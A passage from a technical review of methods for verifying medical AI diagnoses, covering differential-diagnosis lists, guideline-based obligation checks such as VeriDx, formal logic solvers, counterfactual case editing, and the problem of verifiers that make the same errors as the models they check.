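Because Guo and colleagues start from a symptom, their lists can cross organ systems. This approach takes physicians' time, and the training data has only 11 records, covering about 60 diseases. On 242 real cases, the model they trained on this data scored 0.507 for recall of the correct diagnoses after five rounds of questions, compared with 0.475 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model they tested. This score measures the trained model's skill, so it is only indirect evidence that the lists are complete.

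Another approach starts from a disease. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used BMJ Best Practice, a reference that summarizes guidelines and other evidence by condition. They use a language model to turn each entry into records with three fields: the name of a competing condition, the signs and symptoms that distinguish it, and the tests that distinguish it. They prompt the model for "what makes this condition different, not just general symptoms", which should exclude findings such as fatigue in the influenza example.

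A program then rejects incomplete records, and a language model checks the rest against the source, flagging any detail that does not appear there, even if it is medically correct. A verifier would need to be equally strict, because otherwise the model's own beliefs could be mistaken for the guideline's content. Bergamaschi and colleagues used the records to write test cases for medical AI, but a verifier could use them directly. VeriDx, for instance, uses disease profiles in its check.

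A verifier can look up the predicted diagnosis by name, which is much easier than searching by symptoms. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash read a case and choose up to five of 354 titles. It found the right entry in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the disease was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of differential diagnosis cases. The second figure may somewhat understate the model's accuracy. In some of those cases the patient turned out to have the competing condition, and the model may have sensibly chosen that condition's entry instead of the one the researchers had started from.

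Looking up the agent's predicted diagnosis in the guidelines fails if the prediction is so far off that the true disease is not among the differentials listed there, because the verifier will then never consider it. A list based on the patient's main symptom could still include it.

An earlier paper, *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), starts from a category of disease. It provides a tree for each of 25 categories, based on the diagnostic criteria in guidelines. The tree for acute coronary syndrome starts from a suspicion of the syndrome and branches toward unstable angina and two types of heart attack. Each tree links its diagnoses to the findings that support them. A language model picks the category, then moves down its tree for as long as the patient's findings support one of the branches.

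In this design, the natural competing diagnoses are the others in the same tree. The 25 trees contain 65 final diagnoses, or about 2.6 each, so a verifier would usually have only one or two alternatives to consider. They would help distinguish angina from a heart attack. But if the patient has a pulmonary embolism and the model has chosen the coronary tree, every final diagnosis in that tree is wrong. A verifier would have to question the choice of tree before comparing the diagnoses within it.

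### Exclusions and missing information

An exclusion can remove a competing diagnosis from the list only if the patient's record contradicts that diagnosis. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that checks this with formal rules. Each rule has strong, moderate and weak triggers, along with hard exclusions that override them. VerClin labels every condition in a rule as supported, contradicted, both or unknown.

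Fan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient, a 52-year-old man whose chest feels tight when he climbs stairs. His first troponin test is normal, but he has recently taken a 13-hour flight and his left calf is sore. The normal troponin is evidence against a heart attack but not against a blood clot, which the flight and the sore calf suggest. If nobody has scanned his leg, VerClin treats the scan result as unknown and keeps the clot on the list. GLEAN's judge can answer only YES or NO, so its rating can't distinguish a finding that contradicts a disease from one that nobody looked for.

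VerClin also stops dangerous conditions from sinking to the bottom of the list. It orders the guidance that applies to a patient by

position = 1 + priority rank + trigger rank

where priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low) and the trigger from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). Critical guidance with a weak trigger scores 3 and appears before low-priority guidance with a strong trigger, which scores 4. This order determines what a doctor reads first. It is not an estimate of which disease the patient has.

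On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 50.4 with VerClin and 45.7 when it received five relevant passages from the same source. On a smaller set of reasoning and safety questions, both methods scored 90.5%. But the text used as guidelines came from the grading rubrics of other HealthBench conversations, and Fan and colleagues corrected the rules using failures on the same benchmarks they used to test the method. They also did not evaluate errors in the extracted rules. Such errors could be serious in a verifier, because one mistaken exclusion would remove the correct diagnosis.

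The evidence is better for letting a program apply the rules after a model has read the record, although it concerns treatment. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that were given the same guidelines and the same small model, Qwen3-8B. On one benchmark, the system that ran the guideline as code reached the reference conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best system in which the model followed the guideline itself. On another, accuracy was nearly equal, but the coded version needed two model calls per case, while a system of cooperating agents needed about 21.

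### Asking a model for the closest mimic

A model can also name a rival without any guideline. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Ruling Out to Rule In*, do this to find better documents for answering medical exam questions. In a single call, a model describes the likely answer, H⁺, and the wrong answer most easily confused with it, H⁻. Each document d then receives a score:

S(d) = similarity(d, H⁺) − λ × similarity(d, H⁻)

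With λ set to 1, Contrastive Hypothesis Retrieval lowers the scores of documents about the mimic as much as it raises the scores of documents about the likely answer. It beat the best alternative by an average of four to eight percentage points across three benchmarks, depending on which of three small models answered the questions.

Naming the mimic takes little work and is possible for any disease the model has learned. But a verifier should not copy the formula that subtracts the mimic. If the predicted diagnosis is wrong and the mimic is right, the subtraction makes retrieval less likely to return the documents that could correct the mistake. The verifier should retrieve the mimic's guideline and analyze it as carefully as the guideline for the predicted diagnosis.

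Kim and colleagues had a different problem. When the two descriptions were nearly the same, subtracting one removed useful evidence for the other. They therefore shrink λ as the similarity between the descriptions, c, increases. In the simplest version, λ = 1 − c, so a similarity of 0.9 leaves a penalty of only 0.1. Shrinking the penalty raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

GLEAN could reduce its penalty α in the same way when a competing diagnosis is just another form of the predicted disease. But such a measure would also score biliary colic and cholecystitis as similar, and confusing those two can change the treatment.

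### Separate lists for likely and dangerous conditions

A single ranked list tends to drop conditions that are improbable but deadly. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping three sets of diagnoses for each of 2,697 questions that patients sent to an online medical service. The "plausible" set has up to ten conditions. It includes a "highly likely" set, usually of one to three conditions, and a "safety-critical" set of conditions that a doctor would want to rule out urgently. These two smaller sets can overlap.

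GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 voted on which conditions to include in the sets, and each condition needed at least two votes. Two clinicians then checked the sets for 50 questions. Both clinicians found something missing from 4% of the highly likely sets and 20% of the safety-critical ones. At least one clinician found something missing from 40% and 56%, respectively. Much of the difference between the two measures comes from the clinicians disagreeing over vague questions, but by either measure, the models left conditions out of more of the safety-critical sets.

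Guidelines seem better suited to listing the dangerous causes of a symptom than the likely ones. The dangerous causes of chest pain are much the same for most adults, so a group of doctors could list them once and a verifier could apply the list to every patient with chest pain. The likely causes vary far more with age, history and test results.

### How often a fixed list omits the diagnosis

*MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed lists of diagnoses against clinicians' judgment. The lists came from WikiDoc, a medical encyclopedia with tables of the diseases that can cause a given symptom. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 350 hospital cases, and in 11.4% of them the list omitted the diagnosis the clinicians confirmed.

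Coverage is the share of an agent's misdiagnosed patients whose disease is on the standard list. The list includes the disease of 88.6% of all patients, but coverage is probably lower. The diseases missing from the list are probably unusual, and agents are more likely to get those wrong. If an agent misdiagnoses 20% of patients, including all of the 11.4% whose disease is not on the list, then coverage is only 8.6/20, or 43%.

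The sample was also favorable. Frick and colleagues had already excluded 60.7% of the candidate admissions because WikiDoc had no usable entry for the discharge diagnosis under the patient's main complaint. If the list had missed the diagnosis for all of those patients, it would have included the right one for only about 35% of the original group. That estimate is too low, since some of the excluded patients had only a symptom recorded as their diagnosis, but the figure for an ordinary ward is likely well below 88.6%.

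For comparison, after training on the dataset in the same study, Qwen3-8B ranked the correct diagnosis first in 53.9% of test cases and in the top three in 76.3%. When its first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was therefore second or third about 49% of the time. A verifier could combine the model's shortlist with the guideline's list. The combined list would include the correct diagnosis at least as often as the better list alone, and more often if the other list catches some that the better one misses.

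### Where guidelines fall short, and what can be done

Guidelines go out of date quickly. BMJ Best Practice revised 283 of its US topics between December 2025 and September 2026, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found that 140 of these revisions changed the clinical advice. They tested seven Gemini models on cases where the advice had changed. Without a guideline, the models followed the current advice 70.9% of the time on average. With the new version, they followed it 15 percentage points more often. With the old version, every model did worse than with no guideline, so a verifier that uses outdated guidelines could be worse than one that uses none.

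A hospital can reduce this risk by comparing guideline versions automatically, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did, and extracting the records again whenever the content changes. The problem is probably milder for a list of competing diagnoses than for the rest of a guideline. Many of the changes they looked for concern drugs, doses and surgery, and the conditions that resemble pneumonia don't change from year to year. Diagnostic thresholds do change, though, so a check that relies on a test result needs the current threshold.

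Advice also differs between countries. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote pairs of cases for 82 topics that have both a US and an international edition. Without a guideline, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US cases. Supplying the correct edition raised the international scores by 18.9 points and cut the gap to 5.4 points. Supplying the wrong edition lowered scores on both sets of cases. Both editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems, so even the international one may be a poor fit for a clinic in a poorer country.

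Even with the right edition of a guideline, the verifier should rank the listed diagnoses by how often local patients of the same age have each disease. For example, tuberculosis should be near the top of a list for prolonged fever where the disease is common, and much lower where it is rare.

Rare diseases are harder to cover because a library of 354 topics leaves out most of them, and a list that included them all would be too long to check. Either the rare disease model that Schumacher and colleagues trained or a model asked for the closest mimic could suggest one or two candidates for a particular patient. When no candidate fits, a verdict of "none of these conditions" is more useful than the closest match from a poor list.

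Guidelines also tend to treat each disease as the patient's only one. Wang and colleagues' trees have the same limitation, and each of their 511 test notes has a single discharge diagnosis. VerClin is more flexible because several rules can match the same patient, so it can present guidance for both pneumonia and heart failure without treating either as evidence against the other. A verifier would still need to score the combination as a separate candidate.

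### How many rivals to check

Each additional competing diagnosis takes more computing time and creates another chance of a false alarm. GLEAN's three-guideline version needs 14 model calls, so another guideline adds about five. At each step, GLEAN uses the highest rating among the competing diagnoses, so adding one can increase the penalty on the predicted diagnosis but never reduce it.

The pneumonia example from the previous section can illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical figures. Suppose the agent diagnoses pneumonia in 1,000 breathless patients and is right about 700 of them. The verifier adds rival diagnoses, most probable first, and identifies the correct diagnosis 80% of the time when it is on the list. Each rival has a 5% chance of wrongly beating a correct prediction, independently of the others.

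| Rivals | Last one added | Coverage | Errors caught | False alarms | Extra calls per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart failure | 40% | 96 | 35 | 5 |
| 2 | COPD flare-up | 63% | 152 | 68 | 9 |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism | 80% | 192 | 100 | 14 |
| 4 | Acute bronchitis | 90% | 216 | 130 | 19 |
| 5 | Anxiety | 93% | 224 | 158 | 23 |

The third rival catches 40 more errors and raises 32 more false alarms, which is easily worth it when the disease is a pulmonary embolism. The fifth catches 8 more errors and raises 28 more false alarms. With a better agent, the added false alarms outnumber the added catches sooner. If the agent were right about 900 of the patients and the errors had the same causes, the third rival would catch only 13 more errors and raise 41 more false alarms. Real rivals share findings, so their false alarms would overlap and total somewhat fewer.

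Simply asking for a longer list of diagnoses is an inefficient way to include safety-critical conditions. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini gave an average of 7.5 diagnoses in response to patients' own questions, which covered 74% of the highly likely conditions but only 44% of the safety-critical ones. When the researchers rewrote the questions as neutral case summaries, it gave an average of 3.4 diagnoses, which covered 51% and 25%, respectively.

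Long guidelines can also distract a model. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that retrieving more than three entries helped little, because the extra text offset most of the gain from finding the right entry more often. Short structured extracts worked better than full entries for every model. But GLEAN's judge did better with a full guideline than with an abstract, probably because an abstract leaves out the detailed criteria. An extract that keeps the distinguishing findings and tests could give a judge the detail it needs with less text per competing diagnosis.

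A hospital could reasonably start with two or three probable competing diagnoses, plus any must-not-miss diagnosis that the record does not already rule out. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit of GLEAN's extra checks came from applying them to a fairly small share of cases, so the hospital could check the probable alternatives only when the original diagnosis is uncertain. The must-not-miss conditions are worth checking even when the verifier is confident, because a confident mistake about one of them could be fatal.

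## Checks that require rivals to be ruled out or that alter the case

Comparing scores can't take account of a test that nobody ordered, or show whether the diagnosing model relied on the findings it cites. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in anyone with a cough could get the same score as one that considered the X-ray.

A verifier can address the missing test by requiring the agent to rule out competing diagnoses before it settles on one. The verifier can also find out what the agent relied on by changing the patient's findings and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

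### Turning each diagnosis into a list of obligations

VeriDx (Cao and Chen, September 2026) treats a diagnosis as a commitment to certain actions. For example, an agent that proposes pulmonary embolism should look for imaging evidence of a clot and consider other causes of breathlessness.

Cao and Chen collected 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory disease and used a language model to extract a profile of each disease. Physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the core features of the disease, the findings for and against it, the conditions that mimic it, the information to check and the essential tests. It also lists closure conditions, which the agent must meet before finalizing the diagnosis.

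The check has four steps:

1. A language model extracts the agent's diagnoses, the evidence it cites, the tests it requests and the conditions it claims to have excluded.
2. VeriDx finds the profile for each diagnosis by name, allowing for synonyms and near matches. If there is no suitable profile, it can generate one.
3. It compares the profile with the patient's record and marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated.
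4. It makes limited changes to the list of diagnoses and the planned tests.

Suppose an agent diagnoses pneumonia in a patient with a fever, a cough, a shadow on the X-ray and a swollen left calf. Part of the check might look like this:

| Obligation | Patient's record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the core features of pneumonia | Fever, cough, shadow on the X-ray | Satisfied |
| Rule out pulmonary embolism | Swollen calf, no scan for a clot | Unresolved |
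| Rule out dangerous mimics before making the diagnosis final | Agent has already made the diagnosis final | Violated |

GLEAN would probably accept this diagnosis, because most of the findings fit pneumonia better than a pulmonary embolism. Pneumonia may well be more likely. If its probability is 85% and that of an embolism is 5%, it is 17 times as likely, but 5% is still too high to ignore for a condition this dangerous. A clear scan would lower the probability of an embolism to about 0.3%, assuming the scan misses one in 20. VeriDx would add the scan to the plan, whereas comparing scores gives no reason to order it.

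Like VerClin, VeriDx never counts missing data as negative, so the embolism stays unresolved until someone scans for a clot.

VeriDx deliberately makes only small revisions and can't rewrite the whole answer, which protects the parts that were already right. It can add a mimic that the agent overlooked, add tests or delay the final diagnosis, but it can delete a diagnosis only if explicit evidence contradicts it. The agent then receives the changes as hints, including an instruction not to restore any deleted diagnosis, so a mistaken deletion would be hard to undo.

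### How VeriDx performed on 188 respiratory cases

Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 difficult cases from real patients, with 1,455 medical images. Each case has three stages, and VeriDx intervenes after the first and second. The agent sees only the results of tests it has ordered, so omitting one puts it at a disadvantage. A language model then scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 against specialists' annotations.

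The table gives the results for GPT-5.5. For the two middle columns, the researchers kept only VeriDx's changes to the diagnoses or only its changes to the tests.

| | No verifier | Diagnoses only | Tests only | Full VeriDx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial list of diagnoses | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Revision after new evidence | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Choice of tests | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
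| Precision of the final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Transparency of the reasoning | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Treatment plan | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The biggest improvements were in revising the diagnosis and choosing tests. With both changes together, diagnostic precision rose by 0.11, more than the sum of the separate gains (0.04 and 0.03). This makes sense because adding a rival diagnosis helps more if the agent also orders the test for it. Precision rose by a similar amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.59 to 0.71) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.60 to 0.70).

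In the tests-only version, the researchers restored the agent's original diagnoses, so the score for the initial list should have stayed near 0.78, but it rose to 0.88. Something other than VeriDx's edits, such as a difference between runs or in the scoring, may therefore have contributed to the gains.

The experiment also measured how much VeriDx improved an agent's answers, not how well it identified wrong ones. Cao and Chen conclude that many diagnostic errors violate commitments made earlier in the reasoning. But they don't report how often wrong diagnoses involved violated obligations, or how often right ones did. A hospital would need both figures to use the labels to decide which cases a doctor should review. The paper also defines rates for dangerous misses, excessive testing and harmful treatment, but gives no results for them.

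Another experiment suggests that the early stages do matter. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.5's first list of diagnoses and tests with the specialists' versions, its final accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Replacing the second list as well raised it to 0.89, but the specialists' second list probably came close to revealing the answer, so this larger gain is weak evidence of the value of better reasoning.

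### What the differential check added

Cao and Chen also removed parts of VeriDx one at a time, again with GPT-5.5. One of these parts, the differential check, examines whether the agent has dealt with the mimics in each profile.

| Version | Revision | Tests | Diagnostic precision | Transparency | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriDx, model-written profiles | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
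| Without differential check | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Without check of core features | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Without closure check | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Without profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Full VeriDx, specialist-written profiles | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Removing the differential check barely affected diagnostic precision, which fell from 0.71 to 0.69. With 188 cases and scores that vary this much between patients, that difference could be due to chance. The drops in transparency, from 0.84 to 0.74, and in treatment planning, from 0.66 to 0.56, are too large to be explained by chance. The differential check therefore seems to improve the quality of the reasoning more than the conclusion. The closure check and the check of core features affected the diagnosis more than the differential check did.

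Those drops are larger than the benefit of VeriDx over having no verifier. The full system scored only about 0.05 higher on transparency and treatment than GPT-5.5 did alone (0.78 and 0.61). Without its differential check, VeriDx scored worse on both than GPT-5.5 alone, perhaps because the remaining parts still changed the list of diagnoses but gave the agent less reason to explain the changes.

Profiles written by specialists did slightly better than those written by a model, by 0.01 to 0.03 on every measure in the table. The small gap is encouraging for hospitals that can't afford to have specialists write hundreds of profiles. But physicians had reviewed the profile library, so the comparison doesn't show that a hospital could do without physician review. Cao and Chen consider physician oversight necessary, particularly for deciding how much weight each mimic and test deserves.

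VeriDx also depends on a language model to extract the agent's claims and judge whether the agent has met its obligations. If that model misreads a contradiction early in the case, the error can carry through to later stages. Cao and Chen have tested the system only in respiratory medicine.

### Recalling what a disease should look like

An earlier system, Dual-Inf, checked for expected findings without a library of profiles. In *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) used one model to list possible diagnoses and the findings that supported them. A second model received only the names of the diagnoses and listed the typical symptoms and test results of each, a step called backward inference. A third compared these with the patient's notes and corrected the supporting findings. If a diagnosis had fewer than three supporting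 findings, the first model ran again, for up to five rounds. A journal later published the paper as *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*.

On 570 notes from medical exercises, Dual-Inf with GPT-4 had a diagnostic accuracy of 0.533, compared with 0.472 for the best alternative. Accuracy fell to 0.497 without backward inference (recalling symptoms) and to 0.453 without repeated attempts, so the repeated attempts contributed more.

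Dual-Inf counts the findings that support a diagnosis without checking whether they favor it over another. One note described a young man with chest pain, breathlessness, a mild fever and a productive cough after a car crash. Dual-Inf correctly added hemothorax (blood around the lung), citing the chest pain, the breathlessness and reduced breath sounds. But all three findings also fit a collapsed lung, which was already on its list. Dual-Inf never listed pneumonia, which was in the reference answer and would have explained the fever and cough.

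### Searching for a state in which the diagnosis is false

In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model's judgment with a logic solver called Z3 to check chest X-ray reports written by models that can read images. Each report has a findings section and a diagnoses section, and the solver tests whether the diagnoses follow from the findings.

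GPT-5.2 first converted clinical guidelines into logical rules, which clinicians corrected. Another language model then marked each possible finding in a report as true or false. To test a diagnosis d, the solver looks for a state in which all of this holds:

findings AND rules AND NOT d

If such a state exists, the patient could have these findings without having d. If there is no such state, the findings and rules prove d. This gives four outcomes:

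| | Report includes d | Report omits d |
|---|---|---|
| No such state exists | Supported | Missed |
| Such a state exists | Unsupported | Correctly omitted |

For example, one rule might be that a blunted costophrenic angle (a rounding of the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm) means there is fluid around the lung. Suppose a report describes the blunting but diagnoses only pneumonia, and none of its findings prove pneumonia under the rules. The solver would mark the fluid as missed and the pneumonia as unsupported.

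Unlike GLEAN, the solver doesn't need a list of competing diagnoses. It considers every state the rules allow, so it can reject a diagnosis even if nobody has thought of the correct one. But it requires proof, and most diagnoses are only probable. Abdominal pain, vomiting and gallstones suggest cholecystitis, but a patient can have all three without it. The solver would mark the diagnosis as unsupported unless a rule treated those findings as sufficient, and that rule would be wrong for some patients. The method suits X-rays better because some X-ray diagnoses do little more than name what the image shows.

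Singh and colleagues also treat any finding the report doesn't mention as absent, the opposite of VeriDx's approach. This is reasonable for an X-ray report, because radiologists normally mention any significant abnormality they see. In a hospital record, the same rule would count a test nobody ordered as negative.

The researchers tested seven models on five sets of chest X-rays. The weakest model, Llava-Vicuna-7B, made diagnoses that its own findings supported only 47% of the time, compared with 94% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But Qwen3-VL-8B stated only 43% of the diagnoses that its findings proved. The paper also reports "soundness" scores above 0.95 for all seven models. It defines soundness as the share of diagnoses that the findings support, so these scores should match the 47% and 94% figures. Perhaps the researchers counted reports with no diagnoses as perfectly sound.

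Deleting the unsupported diagnoses raised precision (the share of a model's diagnoses that were correct), but it also removed some correct diagnoses, which lowered recall (the share of true diagnoses the model found). On one dataset, MedGemma-27B's precision rose by 17.8 percentage points and its recall fell by 3.3 points. On another, Lingshu-7B's precision rose by only 0.3 points and its recall fell by 9.2 points, a loss that outweighs the gain in most clinical settings.

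The solver's proof holds only if the rules and the translation of the findings are correct. Experts checked 100 translations and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The proof also relies on the report being accurate. If a model describes a blunted angle that isn't in the image, the solver will confirm fluid that the patient doesn't have.

### Changing the findings to test the diagnosis

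Altering the case can test whether a diagnosis depends on the evidence the model cites for it. In the earlier cholecystitis example, the odds against pancreatitis were 0.09 with a high lipase result. Deleting the result should return the odds to 1.57, and replacing it with a normal one should raise them to about 15. If neither change affects the model's confidence much, the model isn't using the lipase result, even if it cites the result in its explanation.

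*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system built around counterfactual case editing, the paper's term for such changes. A model lists the three most likely diagnoses, chooses up to five medical specialties, and then plays a specialist in each. For each diagnosis, each specialist picks out the supporting findings and changes only those. It can negate, delete or replace a finding, make it milder or more severe, or insert a new one. A filter rejects edits that change too much of the text.

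The system measures the effect of each edit with the Counterfactual Probability Gap:

CPG = |P(d | C) − P(d′ | C′)|

C is the original case and C′ is the edited one. P(d | C) is the model's probability for the diagnosis being tested, and P(d′ | C′) is its probability for the diagnosis it gives after the edit. The specialists see the edits the system ranks as most informative and discuss the case for several rounds. If at least 75% of them agree, their diagnosis is final. Otherwise, another model acts as judge.

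The formula is flawed because d and d′ can be different diseases. Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 80%, then gives bronchitis 80% after an edit deletes the shadow on the X-ray. The gap is zero, although the edit changed the diagnosis. You et al. partly correct for this by also favoring edits that change the diagnosis when selecting which to show, but the specialists still see the gap and can misread it.

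This happened in the paper's example, a man with fluid in his lungs after a severe brain hemorrhage. When an edit removed the findings of a normal heart scan and no other causes, the diagnosis changed from acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure, to fluid caused by heart disease. One of the specialists still dismissed those findings as uninformative because the gap was small.

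A large drop in confidence after a finding is removed can also mislead. Deleting the pink, frothy fluid in the man's airway from the case description greatly reduced the model's confidence in neurogenic pulmonary edema, in which a brain injury causes fluid to build up in the lungs. This was the correct diagnosis, but the froth also fits ARDS, so it was weak evidence for choosing between them. The brain hemorrhage was better evidence, and it eventually persuaded the specialist who had favored ARDS.

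It would be better to measure how an edit changes the odds between the diagnosis and a particular rival, r:

implied likelihood ratio = [P(d | C) / P(r | C)] / [P(d | C′) / P(r | C′)]

If the edit deletes one finding, then by Bayes' theorem this is the likelihood ratio the model implicitly assigns to that finding, given the rest of the case. The ratio should be near 1 for the froth and much higher for the brain hemorrhage. A verifier could compare the model's ratios with published ones. You and colleagues did not test this.

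### Accuracy and corrections with edited cases

You et al. tested seven models on three datasets: 80 of the abdominal patients from MIMIC-CDM, 100 published case reports from MedCaseReasoning and 80 emergency cases from ER-Reason. For the two largest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini, they used only about 50 cases from each dataset. For each model, the table compares case editing with the alternative that had the highest average accuracy.

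| Model | Method | MIMIC-CDM | MedCaseReasoning | ER-Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best alternative | 71.3% | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Case editing | 75.4% | 22.7% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Best alternative | 88.5% | 50.7% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Case editing | 90.4% | 54.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Best alternative | 90.4% | 60.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Case editing | 93.6% | 66.0% | 26.7% |

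Case editing had the highest average accuracy for all seven models. The consistency is encouraging, but its improvement over the best alternative was not statistically significant for any of them.

The researchers also removed case editing from the system but kept the discussion. Llama's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of only six patients out of 30. The full system scored only 22.7% on the larger set of 100 cases from the same dataset, so these 30 were unusually favorable to it. The result suggests that editing the cases helps, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

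With Llama, the discussion corrected wrong diagnoses more often than it changed right ones to wrong ones. You et al. report correction rates of 32.3% on MIMIC-CDM, 12.5% on MedCaseReasoning and 12.0% on ER-Reason. These are probably percentages of changed diagnoses, not of all cases, because the specialists rarely changed their diagnoses on MIMIC-CDM. If so, at least 75% of the changes on the other two datasets replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. DeepSeek-R1's specialists changed their diagnoses less often than Llama's, so a stronger model may benefit less from the discussion.

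The final diagnosis must also be one of the three the model listed at the start, whereas VeriDx can add a mimic from a disease profile.

Editing evidence that supports a diagnosis should usually make the model less confident in it, but this doesn't always happen. Llama's confidence fell after 79% to 90% of the edits that left its diagnosis the same, depending on the dataset. DeepSeek-R1's fell after only 50% of such edits on MedCaseReasoning and 58% on ER-Reason. The researchers took Llama's probabilities directly from its output, but asked larger models to state theirs when the direct figures were unavailable. Stated probabilities may be too unreliable for this test, which would be a problem for hospitals that use commercial models.

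Two physicians compared 12 pairs of explanations, one from case editing and one from an ordinary step-by-step prompt. They trusted the case-editing explanation more in 67% of their ratings and the ordinary one more in 17%. But they agreed on only half the pairs, and they marked 37.5% of the case-editing explanations as containing a factual error. The explanations came from two small models, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

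### Auditing which findings a model uses

Edits can also reveal unsound reasoning behind a correct diagnosis. In July 2026, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested five small open models in this way. They split each case into six or eight pieces of evidence, showed the model every combination of them, and had it choose from a list of diagnoses. For each combination, they calculated a margin:

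margin(d) = log P(d) − log P(closest competitor)

The margin is the log odds of a diagnosis against its strongest rival, so it avoids the main flaw in the Counterfactual Probability Gap. The margin becomes negative if an edit makes a rival more probable than the diagnosis.

One patient had myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and a family history of it. Removing the family history cut Qwen2.5-7B's margin by 9.50, which lowered the odds in favor of myasthenia gravis by a factor of about 13,000 (e^9.50), but the diagnosis remained the model's first choice. BioMistral-7B's margin fell by 6.13, and its first choice changed.

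Family history is relevant to myasthenia gravis, but a likelihood ratio of 13,000 is hard to justify. Even if every patient with myasthenia gravis had an affected relative, that ratio would require that at most one in 13,000 patients with the competing disease had one. The model was probably reacting to the name of the disease in the notes. Comparing scores would not have revealed this, because the family history does support the diagnosis and the diagnosis was right.

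Some errors appear only when findings occur together. For two findings, a and b, Liao and colleagues measure the combined effect as:

interaction = margin(a and b) − margin(a) − margin(b) + margin(neither)

Suppose the margin for a diagnosis is −1.0 with neither finding, −0.5 with only the first, −0.4 with only the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, so the two findings together raise the margin by 1.4 more than the sum of their separate effects.

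Five medical reviewers judged 111 of 130 strong interactions valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In some of the invalid ones, the absence of recent travel increased support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, or for an asthma attack. In others, details about a rash supported a groin hernia. All 11 came from a group of 20 that a program had flagged for misusing absent or negative findings. The sample deliberately included suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 overstates how common such errors are.

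Testing one finding at a time caught none of the 11 errors, and testing pairs caught four. Testing combinations of up to three caught all 11, but the researchers had used those same combinations to find the errors, so larger ones might reveal more. The number of case versions needed also rises quickly, from 9 for testing eight findings one at a time to 93 for testing them in combinations of up to three.

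An invalid interaction doesn't always affect the diagnosis. In one hernia case, removing the skin details raised the margin for hernia but left its rank unchanged. The meaning of a finding also depends on the disease. For example, skin symptoms are good evidence for lupus. An audit therefore has to check the model's use of a finding with a clinician or against a guideline.

Deleting text can also create false alarms. When Liao and colleagues marked the hidden findings as "not specified" instead of deleting them, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen2.5-7B, but from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral-7B. Most of BioMistral's apparent errors seem to have come from the deletion itself. A verifier that edits cases should try both methods before it concludes that a model has misused the evidence.

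## When the check makes the same mistake as the model

Most verifiers also rely on language models, so they may misjudge the same patients as the model they check. Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung because it ignored the patient's history of blood clots. A verifier that also ignores this history will probably approve the diagnosis. Comparing the collapsed lung with a pulmonary embolism won't help, because the comparison will leave out the history that favors the embolism.

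### Why overall accuracy can mislead

A verifier's errors are independent of the model's if it misjudges the model's wrong diagnoses no more often than the right ones. A verifier can prevent a misdiagnosis only when the model is wrong, so its value depends on how many of the model's errors it catches. It can be accurate across all patients and still miss many of these errors.

Suppose a model misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients. A verifier accepts or rejects each diagnosis and is right for 900 patients. The table gives three examples of how the verifier's 100 mistakes could be distributed among the patients.

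| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's overall accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct diagnoses it rejects | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong diagnoses it accepts | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Share of the model's errors it catches | 90% | 50% | 20% |

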